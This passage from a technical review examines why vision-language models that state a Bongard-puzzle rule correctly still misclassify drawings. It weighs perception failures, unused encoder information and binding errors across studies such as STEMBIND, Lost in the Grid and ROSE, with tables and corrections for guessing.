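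The most serious omission is a human score for classification, since no one knows how often people would classify all twelve drawings in one of these problems correctly. Results on other collections give a rough idea. Raghuraman and colleagues report human accuracies of 83% for amateurs and 94% for experts on Bongard-LOGO, and 91% on Bongard-HOI. If errors were independent, the amateurs would get all twelve images right in 11% of problems and the experts in 48%.

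Those people had to work out the concept from labelled examples, so they would probably have done better if someone had told them the rule. Bongard-HOI also contains some wrong labels, so a perfect score isn't achievable. Even so, the all-images criterion can make people look poor at the task too. This doesn't fully explain the models' low scores, since GPT-4o scored only 65% on Bongard-LOGO with all the labelled examples in its prompt.

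### A fairer test

A fairer test would show the same labelled drawings in both tasks. The model would state the rule in one conversation, then in a separate one it would see the drawings with the rule and classify an unlabelled drawing. The classification task would include the context that Wüst and colleagues left out, and the rule-stating task would provide the paired results missing from Langenfeld and colleagues' averages.

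If a model sees eleven labelled drawings and knows that each side has six, it can classify the twelfth by counting. Holding out one drawing from each side prevents this, but it also leaves the model less information for stating the rule. If Bongard chose each drawing for a purpose, as Depeweg and colleagues argue, a second rule might fit the remaining drawings just as well.

A better test would keep all twelve drawings and add new ones for the model to classify, which would also make memorised labels useless. *RuleForge* already generates its scenes with computer programs, and a similar method could supply new drawings for at least the simpler rules. *Bongard-RWR+* (2025) comes close to a paired design, since it uses the same problems to test both assigning images to sides and choosing the right concept. But choosing a concept from a list is easier than stating it, so such a comparison would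 probably overstate how well models can state rules.

The classification task should also have three versions, which give the model the official rule, its own rule or no rule. If the model did equally well without a rule, it would probably be classifying by similarity to the examples. If it did well with its own wording and badly with the official wording, the official wording would be the problem.

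Scoring should count each drawing separately and correct for guessing. If a model knows the answer for a share k of the drawings and guesses between two equally likely options for the rest, its accuracy is a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. On o1's solved problems, an accuracy of 85% gives k = 70%, so its 15% error rate would mean that it guessed on about 30% of the drawings. The formula assumes that a model either knows or guesses, which is too simple for cases like problem 55, where the models were consistently wrong. The researchers should therefore also publish the score for every drawing.

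Finally, people should do both tasks on the same drawings, with the same number of attempts as the models. If people also misclassified about 15% of the drawings after stating the right rule, o1's error rate would look ordinary. If they made almost no mistakes, much more of the gap would come from a weakness in the model.

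## Errors in seeing the property that the rule mentions

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the model has the right rule but misreads the picture. Wüst and colleagues lean towards this view. They concluded from the classification task that perception was a key issue and that the models could not yet recognize the concepts in these drawings well enough.

### Where visual information can disappear

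A VLM can lose a visual property in three places. The image encoder may fail to record it, for example when a narrow gap between two lines falls inside a single patch. The projector may drop it on the way to the language model. Or the property may reach the language model but have no effect on what the model writes.

The wrong answer looks the same in all three cases, so researchers use probes to tell the cases apart. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the image, such as whether two circles overlap, from the model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors must contain that information in some form. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs' answers with probes on the encoder's output, the projection and the language model's output.

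*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) calls an error a visual-representation failure if the vectors lack the necessary evidence, and a visual-utilization failure if they contain it but the model doesn't use it successfully.

They also note that in most current VLMs the image comes before the question and each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so the visual tokens cannot depend on the question. A triangle produces the same visual tokens whether the question is about its corners, size or position. If Linhares is right that different puzzles need different descriptions of the same drawing, the language model has to get all of those descriptions from one general-purpose set of visual tokens.

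### The spirals of problem 16

In problem 16, the spirals on the two sides turn in opposite directions, going outward from their centres. The table shows the number of correct answers for each direction.

| Model | Clockwise spirals | Counterclockwise spirals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Qwen2-VL | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 16 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
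| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 9 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| o1 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL answered "clockwise" every time, so their 50% accuracy is not evidence of what they saw. Claude and the two Gemini models had a weaker bias toward the same answer. The other three models had no clear bias but did little or no better than chance.

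The encoders may not record the direction of a spiral, or they may record it but the language model defaults to a word it tends to produce. The answers alone can't show which explanation is right. A probe on Qwen2-VL might, since its weights are public, but Wüst and colleagues didn't run one.

When choosing from all 100 pairs of rules, GPT-4o still picked the spiral pair in two of three attempts, and o1 picked it in all three. That pair names both directions, so a model only has to detect spirals in the drawings to choose it. Misreading can therefore produce a gap when a model can identify what the rule is about but not which direction a drawing shows. However, o1 never stated the rule in its own words, so its results on problem 16 are not a case of the gap as defined here.

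### The circles of problem 55

In problem 55, a small circle lies to the left or right of a cavity as seen from inside the figure. Left from inside is also left in the picture when the cavity is at the top of the figure, but it is right in the picture when the cavity is at the bottom.

The table gives the number of correct answers for each drawing, out of three attempts for every model except o1, which had one. The circle is on the left in drawings 1 to 6 and on the right in drawings 7 to 12.

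| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
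| InternVL 2.5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| o1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The models' answers were far too consistent to be random guesses, although their accuracies, from 42% to 50%, were close to chance. Five models each gave the same answer to a drawing in all three attempts. A model guessing at random would do this for all twelve drawings about once in 17 million tries. GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL also agreed with each other on every drawing, and the two Gemini models differed from them on only one. A preference for one word doesn't explain this consistency, since GPT-4o answered "left" for six drawings and "right" for the other six.

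Wüst and colleagues found that the answers correlated strongly with the circle's absolute position in the picture. Most of the models had apparently seen where the circle was, but quite consistently judged whether it was on the left or right of the picture instead of judging from inside the figure. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it mentioned the view from inside the figure only once, and its last line defined "left" simply as to the left of the cavity.

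A model can also label an image correctly while misreading it. In problem 29, the models had to say whether more shapes lay inside or outside a large figure. Their labels were mostly right, but in their written answers, all except Claude miscounted the shapes.

### Replacing images with descriptions

If misreading the images causes the errors, a model should do better when another model reads the images for it. *A Cognitive Paradigm Approach to Probe the Perception-Reasoning Interface in VLMs* (Vaishnav and Tammet, 2025) tested this on 500 puzzles from Bongard-OpenWorld, a collection of photographs with rules such as "a group photo at a wedding reception". Each puzzle has six photographs that fit the rule, six that don't, and one more to classify.

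The study compared three procedures. In the first, the model saw all thirteen photographs at once and gave a rule and a label together. In the second, it summed up the rule in at most 20 words and then classified the last photograph using only that summary. In the third, the description procedure, it described each photograph separately and then worked out the rule and the label from the thirteen descriptions, without the images.

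| Model | All photographs at once | Rule first, then label | Own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 82.2% | 86.8% | 93.6% |

People average 91% on this collection, so both models did slightly better than people when the models worked from their own descriptions. The middle column comes close to a direct test of the gap, because the model applies a rule it has just stated. But GPT-4o's 12% error rate there includes cases where the rule itself was wrong, and Vaishnav and Tammet don't separate these from cases where the model misapplied a correct rule.

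The smaller open models did much worse with their own descriptions. Vaishnav and Tammet gave them GPT-4o's descriptions instead. In a separate test, they gave the models the photograph itself and a rule that GPT-4o had written.

| Model | Own descriptions | GPT-4o's descriptions | Photograph and GPT-4o's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 53.4% | 84.2% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 55.1% | 91.0% | 74.2% |
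| LLaVA 7B | 66.2% | 80.6% | 72.0% |

All three models did better when they had to find the rule from good descriptions than when they had the rule but looked at the photograph themselves. This is fairly strong evidence that their main weakness was reading photographs. Phi-4, a text-only model, reached 92.0% from the same descriptions.

Some of the improvement comes from GPT-4o, though, because its descriptions leave out most of each photograph and keep the details it selected as relevant. When given the rule, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B accepted 98.4% of the photographs that fitted it but rejected only 38.0% of those that didn't. Many of the photographs that didn't fit were near misses, so the model may have seen them well enough but accepted a partial match.

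Descriptions work best for images that are easy to put into words. On Bongard-LOGO's abstract shapes, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored about 50%, no better than guessing. Bongard's own drawings are more like those shapes than like photographs. Grid puzzles such as those in ConceptARC are better suited to comparing images with text descriptions, because a grid can be written into the prompt as text without losing information.

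### Abstract concepts in real photographs

Another possibility is that models have trouble with line drawings as such, because they have seen far more photographs in training. Małkiński and colleagues tested this with Bongard-RWR, 60 puzzles that express Bongard's original concepts in photographs. In their version of problem 36, for example, triangular and round objects replace the drawn triangle and circle.

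GPT-4o rewrote each concept as ten real-world descriptions, a search engine found photographs for them, and GPT-4o kept the photographs it judged to fit. This produced 50 puzzles. After inspecting them, the researchers removed 14 and replaced photographs in 24 others, leaving 12 unchanged. They also made 24 new puzzles by hand.

The construction is an informal test of rule application because GPT-4o checked each photograph against a known concept. People had to correct or discard most of the results.

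The main experiment tested whether models could state the rule. The table gives the best result by any of eight models, first when the model saw the whole puzzle and then when it worked from its own descriptions of the separate pictures.

| Collection | Whole puzzle | Own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Bongard's drawings | 17 of 100 | 21 of 100 |
| Bongard-HOI | 35 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| Bongard-OpenWorld | 40 of 100 | 57 of 100 |
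| Bongard-RWR | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

The best model shown the whole puzzle solved 8% of Bongard-RWR, which uses real-world images, compared with 17% of the original line drawings, while 30 people averaged 65%. If the line drawings had caused the models' errors, Bongard-RWR should have been easier. Małkiński and colleagues conclude that the models are weak at abstract reasoning, whatever the kind of image.

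The result is evidence against an explanation based on drawing style. It is weaker evidence about whether the models fail at reasoning or at seeing, because an abstract property may be harder to see in a photograph than in a drawing. A round object in a photograph also has a colour, a background and usually a more obvious use. Removing such distractions helped some models. In a task where four open models assigned two test pictures to their sides, Phi-3.5-Vision solved 15 more puzzles when the photographs were in greyscale, and InternVL2-8B solved 13 more when they were cropped to squares.

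### Information that the model has but doesn't use

Early probe results suggested that encoders capture more information than the models' answers reflect. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested models on simple questions, such as whether two circles overlap. It reports that open models often answered incorrectly even though probes could recover most of the necessary information both before and after the projection layer.

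*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tests VLMs on six tasks that depend on visual detail. In one, the model must choose which of four marked points corresponds to a reference point. The VLMs often performed at chance even though their encoders had the right representations. Probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder alone, so the information was not lost between layers. Fu and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is the language model's ability to interpret the information it receives.

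Veikherman and colleagues estimated how common this is. They asked two open models about the colour, material or shape of objects in more than 6,000 photographs. Their probe translates each visual token into a ranking of words and checks, for instance, whether "red" ranks above other colours in the part of the image that shows a traffic light. The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

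Because the probe makes mistakes too, they also calculated a lower bound, 1 − a/b. Here a is the share of errors in which the probe detects no evidence in the original image, and b is the same share after the evidence is made harder to see, for example by blurring the object. If the probe often detects evidence even in the altered images, b is small and the bound drops. The bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen, assuming the altered images give a cautious estimate of how the probe behaves when the evidence is missing.

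Increasing the models' attention to the object in question corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found evidence as when it had not. This suggests that the probe had detected information the model could use.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a reason for such failures. VLMs use visual information much better when they can attach a familiar name to it, even if their vectors contain the necessary detail either way. That would fit models that do well with "circle" or "triangle" and badly with the direction of a spiral. It fits problem 96 less obviously, since both shapes there have ordinary names.

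The gap between internal information and answers also appears in models that process video and sound. In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked questions about 500 film clips and put a false detail into some of the questions, such as a blue shirt when the clip shows a maroon one. The models could answer that the visual detail was incorrect, but seven of eight open models did so for at most 16.2% of the false visual details. One of the seven, OmniVinci, caught only 6.6%, although it answered 75.4% of the ordinary visual questions correctly.

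Probes on the models' internal vectors distinguished the two kinds of visual question with up to 86% accuracy. Some of that accuracy came from the wording of the questions, since a classifier given only the questions reached 73.4%. After Nguyen and colleagues removed the part that the wording could predict, the probes still scored between 77% and 81% for seven of the eight models, so the vectors do carry a modest visual signal.

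Raising the score of the rejection options whenever a probe detected a mismatch increased accuracy by 15 points, averaged over ordinary and misleading questions, including those about sound. However, seven of the eight models got worse at the ordinary questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model from 2026, made the opposite mistake. It rejected 94.0% of the false visual details but answered only 50.2% of the ordinary visual questions correctly, because it chose the rejection options too often. Nguyen and colleagues could test only its answers. Probes need access to a model's internal vectors, so most of the evidence about unused information comes from fairly small open models.

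A successful probe also has an advantage over the model it examines, because it learns from labelled examples of the exact question. Its success shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the model has learned to extract it. The language model is not always the weak part, either. Takishita, Gala and colleagues argue in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, based on experiments with three VLMs, that a strong language model can make up for poor visual features.

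### When prior knowledge overrides the picture

A model may also report what a thing normally looks like instead of what the picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar subjects, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a third leg to a chicken. They tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. All five answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. They averaged 17% accuracy on the edited ones, and 76% of their answers matched the usual number or the expected answer.

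The vision encoders did not cause the leg-counting errors, at least in the models that Vo and colleagues could probe. A probe on the encoders reached 95% accuracy on leg counting, while the five models averaged 2% on the edited animals. Removing the background raised overall accuracy from 17% to 38%, presumably because the images then contained fewer cues to the familiar subject.

Vo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the later models GPT-5 and Grok-4. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models give the same answer to a classic optical illusion even after the image has been edited to change the correct answer.

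Knowledge about logos and chickens can't explain much of the gap on Bongard's drawings, which mostly show plain shapes. In a more relevant test, Vo and colleagues made grids in which the number of marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell, and asked models how many marks that cell contained. The models were right 22% of the time, and 56% of their wrong counts matched the grid's pattern. A model that sees a whole Bongard problem might likewise assume that every drawing fits the pattern it has noticed, but the other drawings could not mislead it this way in the classification task, where it saw one drawing at a time.

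### Do the errors fall on properties that are hard to see?

If misreading explains the gap, errors should concentrate on properties that are hard to see. The results by Wüst and colleagues partly support this. In four problems, all eight models classified every drawing correctly in every attempt. The rule in one of these is whether a drawing contains a circle, and in another, whether a triangle is above or below a circle. No model got more than 60% right on problems 54, 55, 61, 75 and 78, all of which have spatial rules.

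Some spatial relations, such as a triangle being above a circle, are not hard to see. The difficult ones seem to require more than locating two shapes, such as taking the view from inside a figure in problem 55.

The problems where o1 stated the rule but misclassified drawings differ in how well other models did on them. Every model did badly on the necks of problem 18, as one would expect if necks are hard to see. But in problem 98, where o1 misclassified four of the triangles and quadrilaterals, the other seven models were right at least 92% of the time. In problem 57, GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL made no mistakes, while o1 scored 67%. The drawings in problems 98 and 57 can't be especially hard for VLMs in general. o1 may have had trouble seeing them for reasons specific to it, or it may have seen them correctly and made a mistake afterward.

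Misreading also does not easily explain how the models found the rules. If o1, like Gemma 3, gives a drawing more visual tokens when it appears on its own, it should have seen the necks better when classifying the drawings than when stating the rule. It could have worked out the rule from one or two clear drawings, but that explanation does not fit problem 98, where the drawings were clear to almost every other model. And misreading cannot explain why a model would describe a drawing correctly and then give it the wrong label.

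## Errors in connecting a known rule to a particular case

A model can read a picture correctly and know the rule, but still get wrong what the rule requires for that picture. For example, a puzzle might show a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing, as in Raven's matrices, a common type of intelligence test. Each picture has one dot, on the left, in the middle or on the right, and each row contains all three positions. In the third row, the first dot is on the left and the second is in the middle, so the missing one should be on the right. A model might describe all eight pictures correctly and name the rule, "positions cycle", but still pick an option with the dot in the middle.

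Binding means connecting the terms of a rule to the particular objects, places or options in a case. The rule in this puzzle doesn't mention the third row or any of the options, so the model has to connect "position" to the dot, detect that the third row still lacks a dot on the right, and find the option that has one.

Cognitive scientists also use "binding" to mean joining features into objects, which an observer must do to tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that VLMs do this with internal indices based on location, and traced errors to failures of those indices. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) gives the example of a model that was asked to describe the objects in one block of a Raven matrix and included elements from neighboring blocks. That model misread the picture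 before it applied any rule. Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, eliminated errors of this kind by training models to point to objects by their coordinates. The model in the dot example made a different kind of error, since it described everything correctly.

### Three questions about the same puzzle

*STEMBIND* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with 2,298 puzzles. Half follow a rule about position, style, attributes, quantity or relations. The other half need a visual operation, such as folding a flat pattern into a solid, rotating an object or completing a partly hidden shape.

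Each puzzle comes with three kinds of question about the same picture. In the perception questions, which average 6.5 per puzzle, the model must identify what the picture contains. In the single rule question, it must select the rule. In the full question, which is the original puzzle, it must pick the option that completes the picture.

He and colleagues tested 24 model configurations, with extended reasoning turned off. Rule accuracy was higher than full accuracy for 22 of them. GPT-5.4 selected the right rule for 60.1% of the puzzles but solved only 31.8%.

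In 1,385 cases, an open Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 model answered the rule question and every perception question about a puzzle correctly. The model's full answer was still wrong in 51.2% of these cases. This conditional failure rate, which requires correct perception as well as the correct rule, was 46.7% for Qwen3.5-27B, the strongest of these models.

Qwen3.5-27B met the condition on only 261 of the 2,298 puzzles, so the result applies to a small part of the test. Even on those puzzles, six or seven perception questions can't cover every detail that the full question depends on, especially when each answer option is also a picture.

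In one published example, the first row of the puzzle combines two cubes with 27 and 48 small faces into one with 75. The second row has solids with 12 and 15 faces, so the answer must have 27, and only option B does. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 all worked out the number 27 but chose D, C and A, respectively.

He et al. classify these as binding errors. But GPT-5.4 chose option C because of its "dense triangular partition", which suggests that the model never counted the faces. A model that miscounted the options' faces would make the same mistake, and that would be an error in seeing.

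### Correcting for guessing

A model may select the right rule more often than the right option simply because the question about the rule is easier. The number of options also matters, because a random guess is more likely to be correct when there are fewer of them.

The earlier correction for Bongard's drawings, k = 2a − 1, turned an accuracy a into the share k of answers that a model knew, assuming two options. With m equally likely options, a = k + (1 − k)/m, so

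k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

The full questions seem to have four options, since the example with the faces has four and no letter is the right answer to more than 26.3% of the questions. The number of options in the rule questions is less certain. He et al. describe two models as scoring at or below chance on them, and one of the two, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 29.6%, which is below chance with three options but above it with four. The table therefore gives both versions.

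| Model | Rule accuracy | Full accuracy | Rule known, if four options | Rule known, if three options | Full answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 67.5% | 33.1% | 57% | 51% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 65.4% | 41.3% | 54% | 48% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.1% | 31.8% | 47% | 40% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.4% | 36.8% | 45% | 38% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.2% | 30.7% | 42% | 34% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 44.7% | 42.2% | 26% | 17% | 23% |
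| Grok 4.2 beta | 31.3% | 28.1% | 8% | −3% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.3% | 35.9% | −1% | −14% | 15% |

A negative value means the model did worse than guessing. The correction widens the gap for models that did well on the rule questions. If both questions had four options, GPT-5.4's gap grows from 28 points to 38. Even if the rule question had only two options, GPT-5.4 would have known 20% of the rules and 9% of the full answers.

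For the weaker models, the direction of the gap depends on how many options the rule question has. With three options, Qwen3.5-Plus and Grok would have more known full answers than known rules. The count of 22 out of 24 is therefore less certain than the large gaps for the models at the top of the table.

Correcting for guessing also raises the 51.2% failure rate to about 68%. The models answered 48.8% of those full questions correctly, but with four options per question, they would have reached that score by knowing only about 32% of the answers and guessing the rest.

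### What a correct rule answer shows

Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than guessing on the rule questions but clearly better than guessing on the full puzzles. Its scores on the nine puzzle types are consistent with a sample of only 345 puzzles, on which guessing would usually score between 20% and 30%. He et al. classify Gemini and Qwen3.5-122B as failing the rule questions rather than succeeding at binding. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how Gemini solved the puzzles whose rules it couldn't select.

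Gemini might have eliminated options that looked wrong, without using any rule. It might also have used a rule to solve the puzzle but failed to recognise its official wording. Or its answers to the rule questions might have been marked wrong because they didn't give one clear final choice. In the last two cases, the rule questions underestimate what Gemini knew.

The rule question can also overestimate what a model knows, because the model can pick the right answer by elimination or luck. If the question has four options, the guessing formula implies that about 22% of GPT-5.4's correct answers to it were lucky guesses.

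He and colleagues checked this by counting a rule answer as correct only if the model also stated a rule that matched the reference. This left 1,100 of the 1,385 cases, and the models still got the full answer wrong in 48% of them, so lucky guesses explain little of the failure rate. In the 285 excluded cases, the models got the full answer wrong roughly 64% of the time, so they solved the puzzle more often when they could state the rule.

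A more serious problem is that knowing the rule helps much more in some puzzles than in others. In the folding puzzles, GPT-5.4 selected the right rule 90% of the time but solved only 28.6%, close to chance. A solver can know that the flat pattern folds into a cube and still not know which faces will touch. The main difficulty is working out how the pattern folds, and a model that can't do that lacks more than the ability to connect a rule to a case.

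The gap between rule accuracy and full accuracy was larger in the visual puzzles for every group of models:

| Models | Gap in puzzles about rules | Gap in visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 0.5 points | 18.5 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 6.9 points | 28.4 points |
| InternVL3.5 | −6.3 points | 10.5 points |
| Gemma 4 | 24.9 points | 27.7 points |

The proprietary models' average of 0.5 points is low partly because of Gemini. Averaged over the five types of rule puzzle, the gap is about 14 points for GPT-5.4 and about 13 for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4's gap on the visual puzzles is about 42 points. So the models do have a gap on ordinary rules about position or quantity, but the headline figures exaggerate it.

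He and colleagues also sorted each model's results into four categories. They labeled a puzzle "can't bind" if the model answered at least one perception question and the rule question correctly but got the full answer wrong. For GPT-5.4, this was 40.9% of the puzzles. A model could meet this standard with only one correct perception answer out of six or seven, so it may have misread much of the puzzle rather than failed to connect the rule to what it saw.

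GPT-5.4 selected the right rule but gave the wrong full answer on 40.9% of the puzzles. It selected the right rule on 60.1% of them and gave the wrong full answer on 68.2%, so if the two were unrelated, both would happen on about 41% (0.601 × 0.682). GPT-5.4 apparently solved about the same share of puzzles whether or not it selected the right rule. It may have known the rule and failed to use it, or the rule may have been of little help in finding the answer.

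### The step where solutions fail

To find out where the models went wrong, He and colleagues divided each solution into four stages, based on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's 1977 theory of reasoning by analogy:

| Stage | What the solver does | Correct in Qwen3.5 models |
|---|---|---|
| Encode | Identifies the objects and their attributes | 43.5% |
| Infer | Works out the rule | 42.2% |
| Map | Connects the rule to the right place or option | 30.5% |
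| Apply | Finds the answer that follows | 45.9% |

GPT-4o judged the written solutions of seven Qwen3.5 models. Mapping, the binding step, was the weakest stage for all seven. Human annotators checked 180 solutions by Qwen3.5-9B, of which 115 had a wrong final answer. The annotators labeled mapping as the first stage to fail in 45% of those 115, compared with 48% for GPT-4o.

The models did better at applying than at mapping, which is odd because finding the answer is supposed to depend on the mapping. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses. A model may also have made the connection without writing it down, which a judge of written solutions could easily mistake for a failure. The annotators disagreed with each other most about the mapping stage, and roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's judgements were inconsistent between stages.

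In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on judging the solutions, He and colleagues gave the same seven models verified information about each puzzle, adding one stage at a time. They never gave the letter of the correct option.

| Information added to the puzzle | Full accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 36.0% |
| A correct description of the picture | 30.0% |
| The description and the rule | 38.1% |
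| The above, and how the rule lines up with the candidate places | 49.0% |
| The above, and a description of the correct answer | 53.4% |
| An irrelevant description only | 26.7% |

Misreading the picture does not seem to have been the main problem, because giving the models a correct description lowered accuracy by 6 points. An irrelevant description lowered it even more, so long text seems to have distracted the models. Accuracy was about 3 points higher with the correct description than with the irrelevant one.

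Information about mapping produced the largest improvement, 10.9 points. This fits the binding explanation, but that information is also closer to the answer than anything supplied before it, so one would expect it to help. The two larger Gemma 4 models were exceptions and improved most when they received the rule.

The failures at the last step are the hardest to explain by binding alone. There, the prompt describes the correct answer, and a model only has to find the option that matches it. The seven models still failed almost half the time. They had no rule to apply, so many of these failures probably came from misreading the options.

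### Why longer reasoning didn't help

He et al. compared ten models with and without their thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. With thinking mode on, perception improved for nine of the ten models, but rule accuracy and full accuracy fell for all ten. One might have expected fewer binding errors, because a model that writes out its reasoning could connect the rule to the case step by step.

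| Change with thinking mode | Perception | Rule | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +2.4 points | −1.8 points | −4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +2.8 points | −1.4 points | −4.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.4 points | −4.8 points | −7.2 points |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | −0.6 points | −6.2 points | −9.1 points |

The models rarely ran out of space. The model that hit the limit most often did so on only 5.4% of the questions, and excluding those questions didn't change the pattern.

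He and colleagues then labelled the first decisive error in 1,800 answers from each mode, without knowing which mode produced each answer. The error that best matches binding, stating the correct rule but applying it to the wrong place or object, rose from 13.8 to 22.4 per 100 answers. Cases where a model stated a rule and later changed it rose from 7.2 to 10.9, while perception errors fell from 9.0 to 6.8.

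The longest third of the reasoning chains had about twice as many binding errors as the shortest third (30.4 versus 15.1 per 100 answers). This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because models tend to write more about harder puzzles. The drop in accuracy between the two modes is better evidence, since both were tested on the same puzzles.

The same count gives a lower estimate of how common binding errors are. Without thinking mode, the models made 60 errors per 100 answers, and 13.8 of those, or 23%, came from applying a correct rule in the wrong place. This is about half the share estimated from the judgements of Qwen3.5-9B's solutions. The two audits covered different models and defined the error differently, so the true share could reasonably be anywhere between the two estimates.

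### Finding the right cells on a board

The clearest evidence for binding errors comes from a test without pictures, because misreading is hard to rule out when a model works from an image. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid of walls and floor. They presented each board both as an image and as rows of text characters.

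In one task, the model gets a board and a single move, such as "left", and has to predict which of five outcomes follows. The player may walk, push a box, run into a wall, fail to push a box blocked by a wall, or fail to push a box blocked by another box. The prompt defines each outcome and explains the rules of the game. The answer depends on only two cells, the one next to the player in the direction of the move and the one after that.

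Four of the five open models scored between 20% and 30% on text boards, where guessing gives 20%. Zhang and colleagues then removed the board and told the models what the two cells contained.

| Model | Text board | Two cells, no board | Text board and two cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 28.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 22.0% | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30.0% | 89.0% | 93.0% |
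| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 20.3% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 81.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |

Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and InternVL3.5-8B could apply the rules to two given cells but failed when they had to find those cells on the board. Corrected for guessing among five outcomes, the 32B model's accuracy was 11% when it had to find the cells and 98% when it was given them. MiniCPM-V 4.6 stayed near chance in every version, so it showed no sign of being able to use the rules.

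The models received the boards as text, so misread images can't explain these results. The 32B model also read the text boards fairly well, correctly naming the contents of a bracketed cell 85.8% of the time. It had trouble working out which cells a given move made relevant, which is binding in the sense used here. However, the models didn't have to state the rule in their own words, so these results don't directly measure the gap between stating a rule and applying it.

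Turning on written reasoning raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, from 22.3% to 85.7% on this task. This is the opposite of the result from STEMBIND. On a text board, a model can find a cell by writing down the player's row and column and adding one. Shapes and folded solids are much harder to track in words, which may be why long reasoning about them went off course more often.

The two proprietary models, GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored above 86% on all of these basic tests, whether given images or text. But when given an image of a game level and asked for a complete solution, GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% of the levels and Gemini solved 82.2%. Replacing the image with text changed these scores by less than 5 percentage points.

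Their failures came later, in planning. When they saw the board again every few moves, 131 of their 140 failed games ended in a push that made the level impossible to solve. So binding errors in single moves are mainly a problem for the open models in this test, which have at most 32 billion parameters.

### Correct counts and wrong selections

A model may also correctly count the objects that meet a condition and then select the wrong ones. *ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on grids of nearly identical symbols or pictures, with a few that differed from the majority. The models had to count the odd ones or give their coordinates, sometimes only within part of the grid. Thinking mode was off in every model that allowed it.

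Qwen3.6-Plus got 72.8% of the counting questions right on average, but 35.3% of the questions that required coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 93.4% on the counting questions and 70.0% on the coordinate questions. GPT-5.5 had a smaller drop, from 95.4% to 90.1%. One trained person averaged 98.8% over all the tasks.

Some of this drop could come from difficulty writing exact coordinates. Wang and colleagues therefore asked three models to give the coordinates of every odd cell in the grid.

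| Model | Count in the whole grid | Coordinates in the whole grid | Coordinates in a highlighted region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 67.1% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 84.3% |

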